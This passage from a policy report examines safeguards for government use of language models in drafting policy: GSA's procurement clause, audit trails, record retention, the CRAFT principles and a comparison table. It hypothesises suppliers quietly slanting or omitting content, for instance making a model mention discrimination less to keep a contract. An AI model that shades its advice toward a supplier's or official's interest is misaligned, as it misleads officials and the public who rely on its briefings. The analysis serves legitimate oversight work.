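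Hickok also objects that users' complaints usually go to the supplier, which has a conflict of interest. This is partly unfair, because agencies must also set up their own reporting process. Enforcement is a more serious problem. Her organisation was among several that complained to the budget office about xAI's Grok, citing conspiratorial and inflammatory answers, and she reports that the government then expanded its use of the model. She is a party to that dispute, but her account gives no public example of an agency penalising a supplier under the two principles.

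GSA's October 2026 clause uses milder language than earlier drafts, which repeated the two principles that several suppliers and campaigners opposed. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond accurately and objectively. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that the clause applies only where the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying. The clause is mandatory in new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts.

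Two of its terms could help against slant. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and truthfulness, and it can suspend a model at any time. Suppliers must also report, within seven days, any significant change that materially increases bias or makes the outputs less truthful, which partly addresses the problem that a supplier can replace a model overnight. But testing is optional, so an agency can use a model for years without examining it.

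The reporting rule also depends on the supplier knowing that bias has increased. A company that never tests how its model treats AI regulation won't find a change to report. The hospital engineer in the imagined file raised the same objection to a deadline that started only when the supplier confirmed a fault.

Neutrality terms may create a slant. The government can test for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’* that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. If an official complained that a briefing on AI listed racial discrimination among the risks, the supplier might train the model to mention discrimination less often in order to keep its contract. Every agency that uses the model would then receive the altered advice. This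 would be strategic distortion on behalf of the government. No one has shown that this has happened, and a government could more easily ask its own officials for slanted briefings.

### Keeping prompts and drafts

A government needs the prompts and outputs to find out which papers a slanted model affected, but Redbox kept users' inputs for only 30 days. Once those inputs are deleted, nobody can obtain them through a freedom of information request.

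GSA's clause partly improves the record. If a system reasons in steps, searches for documents or carries out tasks by itself, the supplier must summarise the steps the system recorded, including through an audit trail that administrators can use. The trail might show that a model never opened the engineer's submission. If the model opened it and left it out, the trail wouldn't show why, because the clause doesn't require an account of the model's internal reasoning.

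The record may not last, because suppliers must delete government data when a contract ends unless the government directs otherwise. An agency that wants to investigate an old model therefore needs to have kept its own copy of the data. GSA's definition of the outputs that count as government data also excludes logs and metadata. Both choices make sense for security and suppliers' property rights, but they make it harder to investigate a slant discovered late.

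### The CRAFT principles

In July 2026, Fourie and colleagues at Stellenbosch University in South Africa proposed five principles for using language models in policymaking, known as CRAFT: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. CRAFT is an academic proposal and doesn't bind any government.

Control means that officials decide what to use a model for, choose the model and its infrastructure deliberately, and can still do the work without it. Rigour means checking information against the original sources. Accountability requires a named person to answer for each decision that a model contributed to. Fairness means working out, at every stage, whom or what the model has probably under-represented, and filling the gap from other sources. Transparency means disclosing more as the model's role grows from correcting grammar to supplying substance.

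The fairness principle covers omissions more directly than the UK's ten principles do, because officials following it look outside the model's output for what is missing. Fourie and colleagues are mainly concerned with people and countries that are neglected in the training data. Officials could apply the same step to arguments, for instance by asking which objections to an AI bill a model would probably leave out. The proposal doesn't cover a supplier's interest in the policy or whether governments should keep their prompts.

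Fourie and colleagues argue that using a model without saying so isn't plagiarism, since there is no author to steal from. They think officials should still disclose it, because people need to understand how a policy was made before they can accept it as legitimate. In their own paper, for example, they disclose that a model helped collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, wrote the first draft of a table and helped with the final edit. A reader who distrusts the table can therefore see that a model drafted it, which a general statement about AI use wouldn't reveal.

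### Rules for work on AI policy

None of these rules sets separate requirements for work on AI policy. An Irish official follows the same rule when preparing a memo on AI regulation as when preparing one on fisheries. Other governments may have separate requirements, for example in the policies that Australia and the European Commission have for their own staff.

The American memorandum covers every language model an agency buys, however the agency uses it, including models that help to write AI regulations. It "does not govern" agencies' regulatory actions on the use of AI outside government, so agencies don't have to impose the two principles on private companies when they write those regulations.

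The memorandum allows agencies to demand more information where the use calls for it, and suggests that agencies may need extra documents for models that serve the public. Under the existing rules, an agency using a model to draft AI policy could also ask the supplier for the model's standing instructions and for tests of how the model discusses AI companies and AI laws.

Britain and Australia each chose to have people read the responses to one consultation on AI, which has been the closest thing to special treatment. Canada's innovation ministry made no such exception for its AI strategy.

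Suppliers have also contributed to the rules. In the Playbook, the UK government thanks Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft for their support, alongside departments, universities and other bodies. Their knowledge of the products was presumably useful, and nothing shows that they weakened the text. But all four sell AI to governments, and the Playbook's principle on working with suppliers calls for ethical standards and transparency without mentioning a supplier's interest in the policies that its product is used to write.

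The table summarises how far each safeguard binds and which threats it covers.

| Safeguard | Adopter | Binding force | Threat covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, named responsibility | UK, Scotland, Canada, Irish departments | Staff guidance and internal rules | Visible random errors, and a little slant |
| Bans on certain documents | Irish departments | Internal rules, some of them interim | Errors and slant in drafting, but not in research |
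| Public registers of tools | UK central departments, US agencies | Required, with missed deadlines in the US | None directly |
| Disclosure in the text | Ireland's children's department | Internal rule | None directly, but helps readers look for slant |
| Approved tools and data limits | UK, Irish departments, US Senate, GSA | Staff rules and contract terms | Leaks, and some distortion by outsiders |
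| Reading by people | UK and Australia, for one consultation each | One-off commitments | A model's errors, slant and aims at that step |
| Several models | UK transport department, Canada's innovation ministry | Choice of each team | Random error, and slant that the models don't share |
| Neutrality terms | US executive agencies, GSA | Contract terms | Deliberate partisan slant, and other slant if agencies test for it |
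| Audit trail | GSA | Contract term | None directly, but helps to trace errors and slant |
| CRAFT principles | Proposal only | None | Random error and some slant |
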